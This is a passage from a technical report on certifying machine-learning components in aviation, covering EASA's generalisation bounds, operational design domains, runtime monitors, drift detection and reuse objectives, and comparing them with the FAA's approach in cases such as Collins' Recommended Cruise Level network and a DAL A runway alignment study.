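If *M*(*f*) is the measured error and ε is the margin for sampling, the error in service is at most *M*(*f*) + ε + *D*, at the confidence level the team chose for ε.

Suppose a team has proved that its detector fails at most once in 100,000 approaches in the test conditions. In service, 1% of approaches take place in a kind of haze that never occurs in the test data, and the other 99% match the test conditions, so *D* is 0.01. If the detector fails every time in that haze, it fails on about one approach in 100, a thousand times the target. The 300,000 successful trials could not have revealed this because none of them included the haze.

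The limit can be much too pessimistic when the team knows which conditions have changed. In the earlier example, the share of low-sun images rose from 10% in the test to 50% in service. If nothing else changed, *D* is 0.4, but the error rate rose by only 2 points, which is 0.4 times the 5-point difference between the miss rates in low and high sun. A team can do this calculation for any condition it has tested separately, but it has to allow for an error rate of up to 100% in an untested condition.

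Measuring *D* is no easier than testing the model. To rule out an untested condition that affects one approach in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 randomly chosen approaches from real service. A new aircraft system has not yet entered service, so there are no such approaches to sample. LM-14 does not help either if the training and test images come from the same collection, because both can lack the same conditions.

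### What researchers found when they applied the bounds

The MLEAP project, which studied data completeness for EASA, also tried generalisation bounds. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the researchers calculated bounds before and after training. They started with networks that classify pictures of clothing, then moved on to the aviation use cases.

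The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, which gave it more confidence that their behaviour on the test data would persist, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The results also varied with the network's architecture, so the researchers could not draw general conclusions from one method. The bounds were precise for the networks with the least freedom to fit their training data, which is consistent with the mathematics.

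The project's literature review found that some measures based on the size of a model's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so models that score better on them tend to do worse on new data. A team that chose its model by such a measure could make the aircraft less safe while reporting a better score in its certification file.

The MLEAP Consortium recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, developers use separate data to attach to each output a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The range gives the rest of the system a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, but the standard version also relies on new data being like the old.

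Dalla Corte applies the test-based approach to a helicopter's runway alignment system, in which a network predicts changes in the flight path. The thesis defines an exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error exceeds a safety threshold. For failures with major consequences, the measured rate must be at most 5% − ε. The bound must hold with δ = 0.0001, far stricter than the usual 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin ε of 1 percentage point then requires about 49,518 independent samples. An illustrative data set in the thesis has 7,284, which would give a margin of 2.6 points and limit the measured rate to 2.4%.

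The thesis also limits the exceedance rate to 7.5% in the conditions where the model does worst, but it adds no margin for sampling error. One reason is that the extra samples needed for a small margin would distort the proportions in the data set. In the illustration, the worst condition has 96 samples and passes with an exceedance rate of 4.8%, but the true rate could be about 10%. A team could avoid the distortion by collecting extra samples of rare conditions in a separate test set and leaving the representative set unchanged.

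Even a proven rate of 5% per prediction is far from one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Dalla Corte presents the 5% as a constraint on the model, to be combined with monitoring, fallback functions and operating limits. Dalla Corte also questions whether the hourly targets for hardware suit AI at all.

### Whether bounds should remain an objective

The best argument for LM-04 is that it requires a team to choose its test set size and confidence level in advance. Without a bound, a developer could report 40 misses in 2,000 images as a miss rate of 2% and use that figure unadjusted in the safety assessment. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for a clear link between AI assurance and the safety assessment, and a margin on the measured error provides one. A test-based bound also works for any architecture, including the deep networks on which the other methods failed.

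Critics can point out that LM-09 already requires a performance test, and that a confidence interval on its result would give the same margin. LM-14 becomes circular if the team derives its bound from the test set and then verifies it on the same set. EASA also acknowledges that the bounds apply to average performance, so a detector can meet a tight bound and still miss one runway in five in rain at dusk. EASA's suggested procedure therefore includes searching for regions of the ODD with high error rates.

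In a bound with δ = 0.0001, δ covers only the chance of bad luck in drawing the sample. It does not include the chance that the team drew the sample from the wrong conditions, which is probably much larger than one in 10,000 for a new system. Reading the bound as 99.99% certainty that the system is safe enough would therefore give false confidence.

The objective also affects which systems can be approved. EASA expects the bounds to be harder to provide for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and gives this as one reason for initially restricting such applications to level D. If the bounds add little to the evidence, the difficulty of providing them is a weak reason for the restriction.

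A narrower version of the objective seems worth keeping. It would require a test-based limit, a count of the independent approaches or flights behind it, and separate results for the conditions that matter most to safety. Bounds based on model complexity would be optional. For LM-14, the team could check the limit against flights it recorded later, at other airports or with another operator. Such flights could reveal a difference between test and service conditions that the original test set cannot.

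## Operation outside the described conditions and changes after approval

Test evidence carries over to service only if operation stays inside the ODD, or if something notices a departure in time to act. Engineers often confuse three kinds of departure, and each needs a different defence:

- **An input outside the ODD.** A runway detector's ODD starts at a visibility of 5 kilometres, and the aircraft flies into a shower where visibility is 2.
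- **An input inside the ODD but unlike the training data.** Visibility, height and sun are all within their ranges, but the runway is pale concrete in a desert. Every runway in the training set was dark asphalt surrounded by grass.
- **A slow drift of conditions.** Over three years, an airline moves more of its arrivals to dusk, and the window in front of the camera gradually yellows. Each image looks ordinary, but the mix of images no longer matches the test set.

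Fog can cause any of the three. If the ODD excludes fog, a foggy approach is outside it. If the ODD allows light fog but no training image shows any, the approach is inside the ODD but unlike the training data. If the training data include light fog and it then becomes more common at an airport, conditions have drifted. Drift shows only across many flights, so a check on a single image cannot reveal it.

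*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) reserves the term "out-of-distribution" for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, whereas other researchers often use it for any unfamiliar input. The paper also points out that a model can fail on an ordinary image that is inside the ODD and similar to its training data, an error that no check on the conditions will catch.

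### Stability and robustness tests

Before approval, the team tests the trained model on disturbed and difficult inputs. LM-12 covers stability, which means small disturbances such as sensor noise should have little effect on the output. EASA lets the applicant set the acceptable level but wants the disturbances to be representative of the ODD. For instance, if the camera's noise changes each pixel by about two brightness levels, the team might require the estimated runway edge to move by no more than one pixel.

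The stability tests have to cover the whole ODD, including edge cases (a rare value of one parameter) and corner cases (rare values of several parameters at once). They also cover singular points. An altitude difference of zero could be a singular point for a collision-avoidance network, because the best advice may switch abruptly there from climbing to descending.

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. EASA suggests three groups of tests: difficult cases within the ODD, out-of-distribution cases and adversarial cases. An optimisation program can search for adversarial cases automatically, and the team can add them to the training data and retrain. The team then needs new cases to test the retrained model. Formal methods could help too, but so far they mostly establish properties in a small region around one input, which provides little evidence about the rest of the ODD.

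The experiments of Dario and colleagues show what such tests can reveal. They trained a small runway detector on synthetic images from LARD, a public collection, and counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. They then degraded the same images at three levels of severity:

| Degradation | Slight | Medium | Severe |
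|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% wrong | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Fog did less harm than noise, although a person would probably worry more about fog. Before acting on this result, a team would have to check that its camera can produce that much noise and that the artificial fog resembles real fog.

### Checking the inputs in flight

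Robustness tests cannot include every condition, so EASA also asks for monitoring in operation. EXP-05 requires the system to be able to check that its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. EXP-06 requires a check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits. Under EXP-04 and EXP-07, the system gives a confidence level for an output and checks that it is high enough.

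Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway detector:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a bank angle of at most 10 degrees.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
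- The model monitor examines numbers from the network's last layer before the output. Engineers record these numbers for correct detections and draw boxes around the clusters they form. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

The published results give each outcome as a share of all images. Converted into miss and false-alarm rates, they are:

| Monitor | Wrong images missed | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
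|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors but also rejected 39% of the good images. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images (last column) at 20.2%, and all three monitors together reduced it only to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

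The false-alarm figure somewhat overstates the ODD monitor's errors, because it includes images outside the ODD that the detector happened to get right. The monitor is meant to reject those images, since the test evidence does not cover them. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple, so a more sophisticated one might perform better.

On degraded images, the out-of-distribution monitor's results varied widely. With slight noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of those the detector got right. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate almost doubled, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, barely more than the 19.1% it rejected of ordinary ones, and it missed 85% of the detector's errors. The monitor measures brightness and edges, so it can detect only changes that affect them.

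The written ODD for this detector required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the ODD monitor received no weather data, so it could not have detected fog. Teams should therefore identify which sensor will measure each ODD parameter in flight. For any parameter without a sensor, they need either an image-based monitor or an operating procedure, such as a weather check before departure.

Separate limits on each parameter also admit impossible or untested combinations. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data with a mathematical function that can also serve as a monitor, warning before the system leaves the boundary. This could capture combinations better than a table of ranges. But a boundary drawn around the data excludes any legitimate condition that the team forgot to collect, so it cannot distinguish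 inputs outside the intended conditions from legitimate ones missing from the data.

### Comparing the output with independent information

A monitor can also check the network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The network estimates the positions of the four runway corners in the image and the uncertainty of each. The system calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these estimates, given the runway's known dimensions. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and attitude, and compares the results with the network's estimates.

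The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, and the two spare coordinates make the check possible. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known length look like that, so the mismatch was large. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation images, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. The experiment covered only one kind of large, artificial fault, so it does not measure how often the check would miss natural ones.

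The check depends on accurate uncertainties. If they are accurate, the sum of squared mismatches, each divided by its variance, exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 images. At six images a second, an alarm set at that level would sound falsely about 22 times an hour. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's uncertainties were about 20% too small, which would raise the rate to roughly 180 an hour. They suggest enlarging the uncertainties to correct this, but that may not work for images unlike the validation data.

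Errors that are consistent with each other can also go undetected. If the network finds a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly but the calculated position is wrong.

Comparison with satellite navigation would catch that mistake, but it has limits. If the satellite position has a typical error of 3 metres and the visual position has an independent typical error of 4 metres, the typical difference between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. With six comparisons a second, an alarm set to sound when the difference exceeds 20 metres would give about 1.4 false alarms an hour. A visual error of 10 metres, the most the landing system in an earlier example could tolerate, would fail to trigger the alarm in about 98% of comparisons. The check is also unavailable when the satellite signal is lost, which may be when the visual system matters most.

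### Handing over to another function

After a rejection, the system needs a fallback. It can skip a single image and rely on a tracker until the next one, but a longer problem calls for a different source of guidance, such as a radio landing aid, or for the pilot to abandon the approach. The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the network. In fog, a radio landing aid still works, but a pilot looking for the runway may see no more than the camera does.

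Handover to the pilot takes time, so the monitor has to start it before the model becomes unreliable. If the system waits one second for six successive rejections and the pilot takes three more seconds to respond, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 280 metres and, on a 3-degree approach, descends about 15 metres. A team that has trained and tested a detector at bank angles up to 35 degrees, for example, could set the monitor to start the handover at 30 degrees.

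In Proposed Issue 03, EASA extends its guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. With nobody on board or watching, the fallback has to be automatic, and an unnecessary handover could create a hazard. The safety assessment should therefore cover false alarms as well as missed errors.

### What assurance the monitor needs

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that monitors and redundancy are part of the system architecture under ARP4754B, and that engineers also assign assurance levels at the architecture stage. A monitor's assurance level should therefore depend on how much the safety assessment relies on it. A monitor that is the only safeguard against a wrong position reaching the autopilot needs much more assurance than one that only selects images for later study.

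An ODD monitor made of explicit limits is conventional software, so engineers can trace each limit to a requirement and test it under DO-178C. A monitor whose limits come from data also needs evidence about the data. If the training images lack desert runways, the monitor may reject every desert runway, or accept them all because their brightness is ordinary.

The model monitor can also have a platform gap. If engineers calculate its boxes from 32-bit values on the training computer, the 8-bit values on the flight computer may fall outside them. A compiler may also merge the layer the monitor reads with the next one. The team should therefore set or check the boxes using the inference model on the flight computer.

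Monitors provide less protection when they share equipment with the detector. If a camera fault repeats the last image, the detector and all the image-based monitors receive a normal image of a runway. A conventional check that each image has a new time stamp would detect the fault immediately.

### Recording flights and finding drift

Under EXP-08 and EXP-09, the applicant makes sure that the monitors' results and other operational data can be recorded and retrieved. EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings:

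- The operator monitors safe use of the system, for instance through its existing flight data monitoring programme.
- The applicant carries out a continuous safety assessment, looking for deviations from expected behaviour and for drift away from the original assumptions about the ODD.
- Accident investigators reconstruct what the system received and produced. If the system is airborne, they need a memory unit that survives a crash.

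Recording starts no later than the system does and continues for as long as it operates. The data have to show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, the inputs and outputs during it and, where possible, what preceded it.

The traffic detector's cameras produce 216 megabytes a second, so five minutes of uncompressed images take up about 65 gigabytes, and keeping everything would be expensive. A team could instead keep the images around each alarm and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because the three monitors in the runway experiment missed half the errors, and an archive of alarms alone would contain none of those. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider detection across the whole life of a system. Out-of-distribution detectors can also search recorded flights for unfamiliar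 images.

Changes in the inputs are easier to find than changes in performance, because finding them requires no labels. In an earlier example, a detector missed 1% of aircraft when the sun was high and 6% when it was low, and a tenth of its test images had a low sun. Suppose 62 of the first 400 encounters in service have a low sun. If the share were still 10%, the team would expect 40, give or take 6, so the change is almost certainly real. The expected miss rate rises from 1.5% to about 1.8%, which may be tolerable. The team could not do this calculation for a condition it never tested, such as a yellowed camera window.

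To measure performance, the team needs to know the right answer for each encounter, for example from the other aircraft's radio position reports. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1.5% to 3%, with 90% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 780 encounters. An aircraft with two encounters a day would need more than a year, but a fleet of 50 would need eight days. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to combine data from several operators. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants early how they will detect drift and degraded performance.

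The component cannot correct itself, because its weights are frozen. The quickest protection is usually an operating restriction, such as no automatic approaches at dusk. If the aircraft is unsafe, the authority can impose one through an airworthiness directive. The lasting repair depends on what was wrong:

- If the ODD omitted a condition that matters, the team adds it, collects data for it and tests the model there.
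- If the ODD was right but the data gave a condition too little weight, the team recalculates the error rate with the proportions found in service and passes it to the safety assessment.
- If performance is then inadequate, the team retrains the model, which produces new weights that need verification and implementation again.

### Which changes reopen which objectives

An approved component may also change because its owner wants to use it elsewhere or on newer equipment. Before anyone reuses a model, objective RU-01 requires an impact assessment that compares the intended behaviours, ODDs and performance requirements. In Issue 2, EASA describes four kinds of change. A new installation moves a function to another airport or control centre. A new application gives it another task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft. A new development environment may be a later version of the training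 framework, and a new inference platform is a different computer for running the finished model.

The following table condenses EASA's own. "Closed" means that the applicant can normally reuse evidence from the earlier project.

| Objectives | New installation | New application | New development environment | New inference platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD definition (DA-03) | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
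| Data management (DM-01 to DM-07) | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Preparation for training (LM-01 to LM-03) | Closed | Open | Open | Closed |
| Bounds, training and model tests (LM-04 to LM-15) | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Implementation requirements (IMP-01) | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Implementation and tests (IMP-02 to IMP-11) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Completeness checks (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12) | Open | Open | Open | Open |

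If the inference platform changes, the team has to revisit every implementation objective, but not data collection or training. For a new airport, it has to revisit the data objectives, most of the learning objectives and nearly all of the implementation objectives. EASA expects the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) to stay the same at a new airport, but their limits to change. For example, if the new airport has a 5.5-degree approach, the team has to extend the range of approach angles and collect images from the steeper path.

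A new camera has no column. Because it creates a domain gap, the team should reopen the data objectives, as for a new airport.

EASA mentions no change to these categories in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03. The draft's wider scope could still affect them, because editing a rule can change a rule-based system without any training. A team planning a change should check the draft's table before relying on the Issue 2 version.

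### How far the two gaps can be separated

The difference between the columns for a new airport and a new computer matches the error equation. The platform term, *R*(*g*, *S*) − *R*(*f*, *S*), depends on the inference model *g* and the service conditions *S*. The domain term, *R*(*f*, *S*) − *R*(*f*, *T*), depends on *S* and the trained model *f* but not on *g*. A new computer changes *g* and affects only the platform term, while a new airport changes *S* and affects both terms, even if the software stays the same. Retraining the model for the new airport also means converting the new weights.

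Any joint effect of platform and conditions belongs to the platform term only by convention, but a team can measure it by running both computers on both sets of images. Here are invented error rates for a runway detector that moves to a new airport and a new computer at the same time:

| | Old airport's images | New airport's images |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| New computer | 2.1% | 3.6% |

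The new computer alone adds 0.1 points and the new airport alone adds 1.1, but together they add 1.6. The remaining 0.4 points are the joint effect, which a team would not see if it tested the new computer only on the old images.

The data objectives can therefore stay closed after a change of computer only if the existing images include the conditions in which the two computers might differ. The team can check this under DM-08, which stays open after every change. The learning objectives may also reopen, because the team returns to LM-06 if the new computer requires quantisation beyond the agreed tolerance.

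## Judging the development process or judging the deployed system

Most of EASA's objectives concern the development process, such as how a team chooses data, trains the model and converts it for the flight computer. The US regulator, the FAA, would put more weight on measurements of the finished component. A manufacturer that sells the same equipment in Europe and the United States may have to satisfy both agencies.

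### The FAA's objection and its six characteristics

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. EASA wrote general objectives before approving its first applications. The FAA began examining machine learning in aircraft around 2021 and wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. For each project, the agency and the applicant can agree on an issue paper, which records how they will resolve an unusual certification question.

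The FAA's objection to draft ED-324 is that it emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed artefact, meaning the finished component as installed. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for their own system and then show how the deployed system meets them. The examples in this table are invented, for a network that recommends a cruise altitude in place of a slower calculation:

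| Characteristic | What the applicant examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | The average difference is 90 feet |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The ODD ends at 70 tonnes, and the team records what the network recommends at 75 |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new flights is 110 feet |
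| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the outputs are | The team is 95% confident that the average error is below 120 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Air that is 1 °C warmer changes the recommendation by 60 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | There are data for every combination of weight and temperature ranges |

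The error grows from 90 feet on the data used to build the model to 110 feet on new flights. That 20-foot difference is the generalisation gap, which EASA also wants teams to bound. Sensitivity and data completeness have close counterparts in Issue 2, so an applicant could use many of the same results for both agencies.

None of the six characteristics mentions the computing platform. The platform gap is addressed only because the FAA wants evidence about the deployed system, and only if the team takes its measurements on the flight computer. The domain gap is addressed through data completeness and behaviour outside the ODD.

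The FAA's definition counts every output inside the ODD as intended behaviour, so a detector that misses 20% of runways in rain at dusk shows no unintended behaviour if the ODD includes those conditions. The misses appear only in the expected error, where averaging can hide them. An applicant can make them visible by reporting the expected error separately for each important condition. Cofer (2023), in slides for Collins Aerospace, used "unintended behavior" more broadly than the FAA, for anything unwanted that training might introduce.

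### The argument for assuring the process

The case for process assurance starts from the fact that few projects can run the about 300,000 failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000. SAE International and EUROCAE therefore want ED-324 to limit development errors and unintended behaviour systematically, as existing standards do for conventional software. This reasoning is strongest for rare, catastrophic failures, but the first issue of ED-324 excludes the components that could cause them. At level D, where failures have minor consequences, a test programme of realistic size may be enough.

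A second reason is that some mistakes with data raise the test score. Suppose a team tests a model on 3,000 cases, but 2,400 of them are near-copies of training cases. The model gets 0.5% of the copies wrong and 6% of the new cases. It makes 12 + 36 = 48 errors, so the team reports an error rate of 1.6%, although the rate on new cases is almost four times as high. Repeating the test on the flight computer would give the same misleading figure. A reviewer could find the mistake by checking how the team divided its data into training and test sets.

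Data completeness is on the FAA's list, but a test set can cover the whole ODD and still share cases with the training set. Anyone who evaluates a deployed component therefore needs some evidence about the development process, at least about where the test data came from.

Process assurance also depends on the premise that a disciplined process leads to better components. Decades of service experience support that premise for conventional software, but there is very little such experience with learned components. A joint research project between the FAA and Daedalean offers some encouragement. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that one of the project's main aims was to assess the W-shaped process as a basis for future FAA policy. In flight tests, Daedalean's visual landing system recognised runways both inside and outside its training data. The project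 shows that a team can follow the process and build a working system, but not how much the process contributed, because no second team built the same system without it.

Supporters can also reply that ED-324 already includes performance, since SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with requirements at the system level. The FAA's objection is therefore about emphasis, which can still matter. In the aerial refuelling example by de Cacqueray and colleagues, four lighting conditions must each make up a quarter of the main test set. Suppose the detector misses 10% of aircraft on cloudy afternoons and 2% in each of the other three conditions. The average miss rate in the test is 4%, but if half of all refuelling takes place on cloudy afternoons, the rate in service is 6%. The team has met its data requirements and followed the process, but its main test understates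 the miss rate in service by a third.

### The argument for testing what flies

Pham (2025) explains the reasoning behind the American position in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. Pham, the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, presented these slides as an engineering perspective at an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop.

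Pham starts from how system engineers assign requirements. A requirement to warn below 500 feet, for example, is the same whether a programmer writes the function or a network learns it. That premise is hard to dispute, since the aircraft needs the same warning in either case.

Pham concludes that verification should be independent of the development method too. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace takes a similar view. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Ford told a conference panel that the company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, however it is implemented.

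But the same test can provide different amounts of evidence. If a program compares the altitude with 500, an engineer can test it at 499, 500 and 501 feet, read the line of code and know what it will do at 2,000 feet. For a network, those three tests establish almost nothing about 2,000 feet, so meeting the same requirement with the same confidence takes many more tests. The FAA's list departs from strict independence, because precision and completeness both refer to modelling data, which a handwritten program does not have. The FAA also writes on its *Technical Discipline* page that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

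Another premise is that only the installed component can cause harm. Excellent training records do not help if a converter then pads the images incorrectly. Tests of the installed component would catch this kind of fault, as well as faults in steps that nobody thought to review. The premise supports testing the inference model on the flight computer, which EASA also requires in part. Training records still have value because those tests cover only a sample of possible inputs.

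Some of the disagreement is about words. Pham divides responsibility among four groups:

- Developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance.
- Developers of the model are responsible for its functions and behaviour.
- Implementers are responsible for the final software on the aircraft.
- The applicant is responsible for the safety of the aircraft.

In Pham's scheme, learning assurance covers only the tools that train the model. EASA's definition also includes the data, the model's performance and its ability to generalise. A regulator could give little credit for learning assurance in Pham's sense and still want most of the evidence in Issue 2.

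Both sides also leave open how much evidence is enough. Neogi (2024) raised this question on behalf of NASA at an FAA meeting, in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*. The FAA's six characteristics include no passing thresholds, and EASA leaves most thresholds to the applicant. Two teams could therefore follow the same guidance and do very different amounts of testing.

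A sound plan would use tests on the flight computer to measure how the component performs on the test cases, and process records to check whether those cases were independent and came from the right conditions. The data records are more useful for this check than a detailed training history, because a good test can reveal the effects of poor training but not defects in the test data.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

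Collins Aerospace tried out the FAA's approach with a modest function called Recommended Cruise Level (RCL), which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because RCL only gives advice and the pilot always decides, Collins and the FAA classified it at level D. Evans quotes Ford as saying that RCL was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

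Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence in the white paper with which Collins opened the process:

- The design of the network and its intended use, including its ODD.
- The training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

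The first two items describe the design and the process, so even the FAA's pathfinder project did not rely on product tests alone. The agency and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its usual assurance requirements on the grounds that the network was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

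The published accounts give less detail about how Collins checked the deployed network. Neither includes an error rate, a number of test cases or a comparison between the trained and installed versions. Ford told the panel that the frozen network gives the same output for the same input every time. This makes tests repeatable, but it does not establish that the altitudes the network recommends are correct, or that the training computer and the aircraft computer produce the same output.

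Ordinary software assurance can supply part of the missing check. Even at level D, developers test the compiled program against its high-level requirements. If one requirement is that the network's recommendation stay within 200 feet of the original algorithm's, tests of the installed program against it will include the effects of the new platform.

RCL is also unusually easy to test, because the original algorithm can provide the expected answer for any input and nobody has to collect and label real examples. Suppose the network has four inputs and engineers test 30 values of each, which makes 30⁴ = 810,000 combinations. If the algorithm takes a tenth of a second per answer, one computer can calculate all the expected answers in 22.5 hours. A runway detector cannot be tested this way, because its input is millions of pixels and the correct answer depends on the scene outside.

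The case shows that an applicant and the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network under existing rules, but it offers much less guidance for a camera system. An issue paper establishes how to show compliance but does not approve a product. Neither account reports that the function has entered service.

### Why the first rules stop at level C

The same network can need different assurance levels in different systems. TUM, the Technical University of Munich, illustrates this with a case study of a network that reads airport signs:

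| Role of the network | Who is in control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Announces signs to the pilot | The pilot | D |
| Announces signs and makes an emergency stop at "do not enter" signs | The pilot, who can override the stop | C |
| Supports fully autonomous ground operation of an uncrewed aircraft | The system | A or B |

A limit at level C would permit the first two uses and exclude the third, even if all three used the same weights. EASA's initial limit excludes any ML constituent that contains an item at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

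SAE International and EUROCAE give a similar reason for the limit in ED-324, describing it as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Developers still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The existing software standard, DO-178C, requires the least at level D. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed its objectives and concluded that a network could meet all those that apply at that level. Their method depends on treating training as part of system development. The system engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write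 code.

This arrangement works because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D. The developer still writes ordinary high-level requirements for the function and its performance, and tests the program against them. At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements do apply, so the developer would have to show that the weights are accurate, consistent and traceable. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this infeasible with human review.

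They also considered treating the weights as a parameter data file, like a configuration table. DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. This is practical for a small table of settings, but they thought it impossible for a large network.

A network can therefore pass at level D without a solution to the traceability problem, because the standard requires less at that level. Success with RCL does not show that the same approach would work at level C. ED-324 is meant to address this by using learning assurance in place of the tracing and review that a network cannot support.

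Learned components might still be used in some critical functions despite the limit. ARP4754B allows a lower item level where independent parts back each other up, so a designer might combine a level C network with a conventional level A system that can prevent a catastrophic outcome on its own. The two parts have to be independent, and the conventional part has to detect the network's dangerous errors in time. EASA does not allow such reductions between items inside an ML constituent, so the conventional system would have to be outside it.

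A limit based only on assurance level is crude, because the level reflects the consequences of failure and not how hard the system is to verify. Engineers could check a small network that imitates a lookup table against the correct answer for every entry, even if its function were critical. A camera-based detector at level C is much harder to test. The limit still makes sense as a temporary rule, because mistakes in a new assurance method do less harm at the lower levels.

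### An argument for a level A network

Researchers have started to examine what assurance above level C might require. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Most of the team worked at GE companies. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

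The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and a flight management system uses the estimates to steer. Losing the steering, or steering wrongly, could be catastrophic. Paul and colleagues organise the safety argument around three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to detailed process standards:

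- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** no part of the implementation beyond the required behaviour has an unacceptable impact.

Each property is a claim that the developer supports with evidence. The approach leaves the choice of methods and tools to the developer, which suits the FAA's preference for judging results. Developing the component and qualifying it are separate activities that may not share data. This rule prevents the leak in the earlier example, where most test cases were near-copies of training cases. Both data sets still have to reflect the foreseeable operating conditions, so if the description of those conditions omits something, both sets can omit it.

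The approach handles the platform gap partly by assuming that the system prepares images in the same way during development, qualification and operation. This preparation takes place before the network component, and engineers verify it separately by conventional methods. The argument depends on that verification to catch a mismatch such as the different image-resizing routines in the earlier example.

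Innocuity is the hardest property to establish. With conventional code, engineers can look for parts that no requirement needs, but nobody can divide a network's weights this way. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to identify every way the component could fail and to write a requirement that limits the harm from each. If the list is complete, no unacceptable impact remains. They acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world, so the list may omit a failure, just as an ODD may omit a condition.

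One of their requirements shows how other equipment could limit the harm. The flight management system must announce a failure when the three estimates all disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At six cycles a second, this takes about 1.7 seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. If it were heading 2 degrees off the centre line, it would move about 3.5 metres sideways. The designers would have to show that the runway has room for this error.

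Two networks could also make the same mistake, for instance if they learned from the same images. The three estimates would then not all disagree, so on a literal reading the alarm would not sound. Three cameras protect well against a broken lens but less well against a weakness that the networks share. The Overarching Properties give developers a clear structure for such arguments, but not the evidence that level A would need.

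### Approvals and policy in 2026

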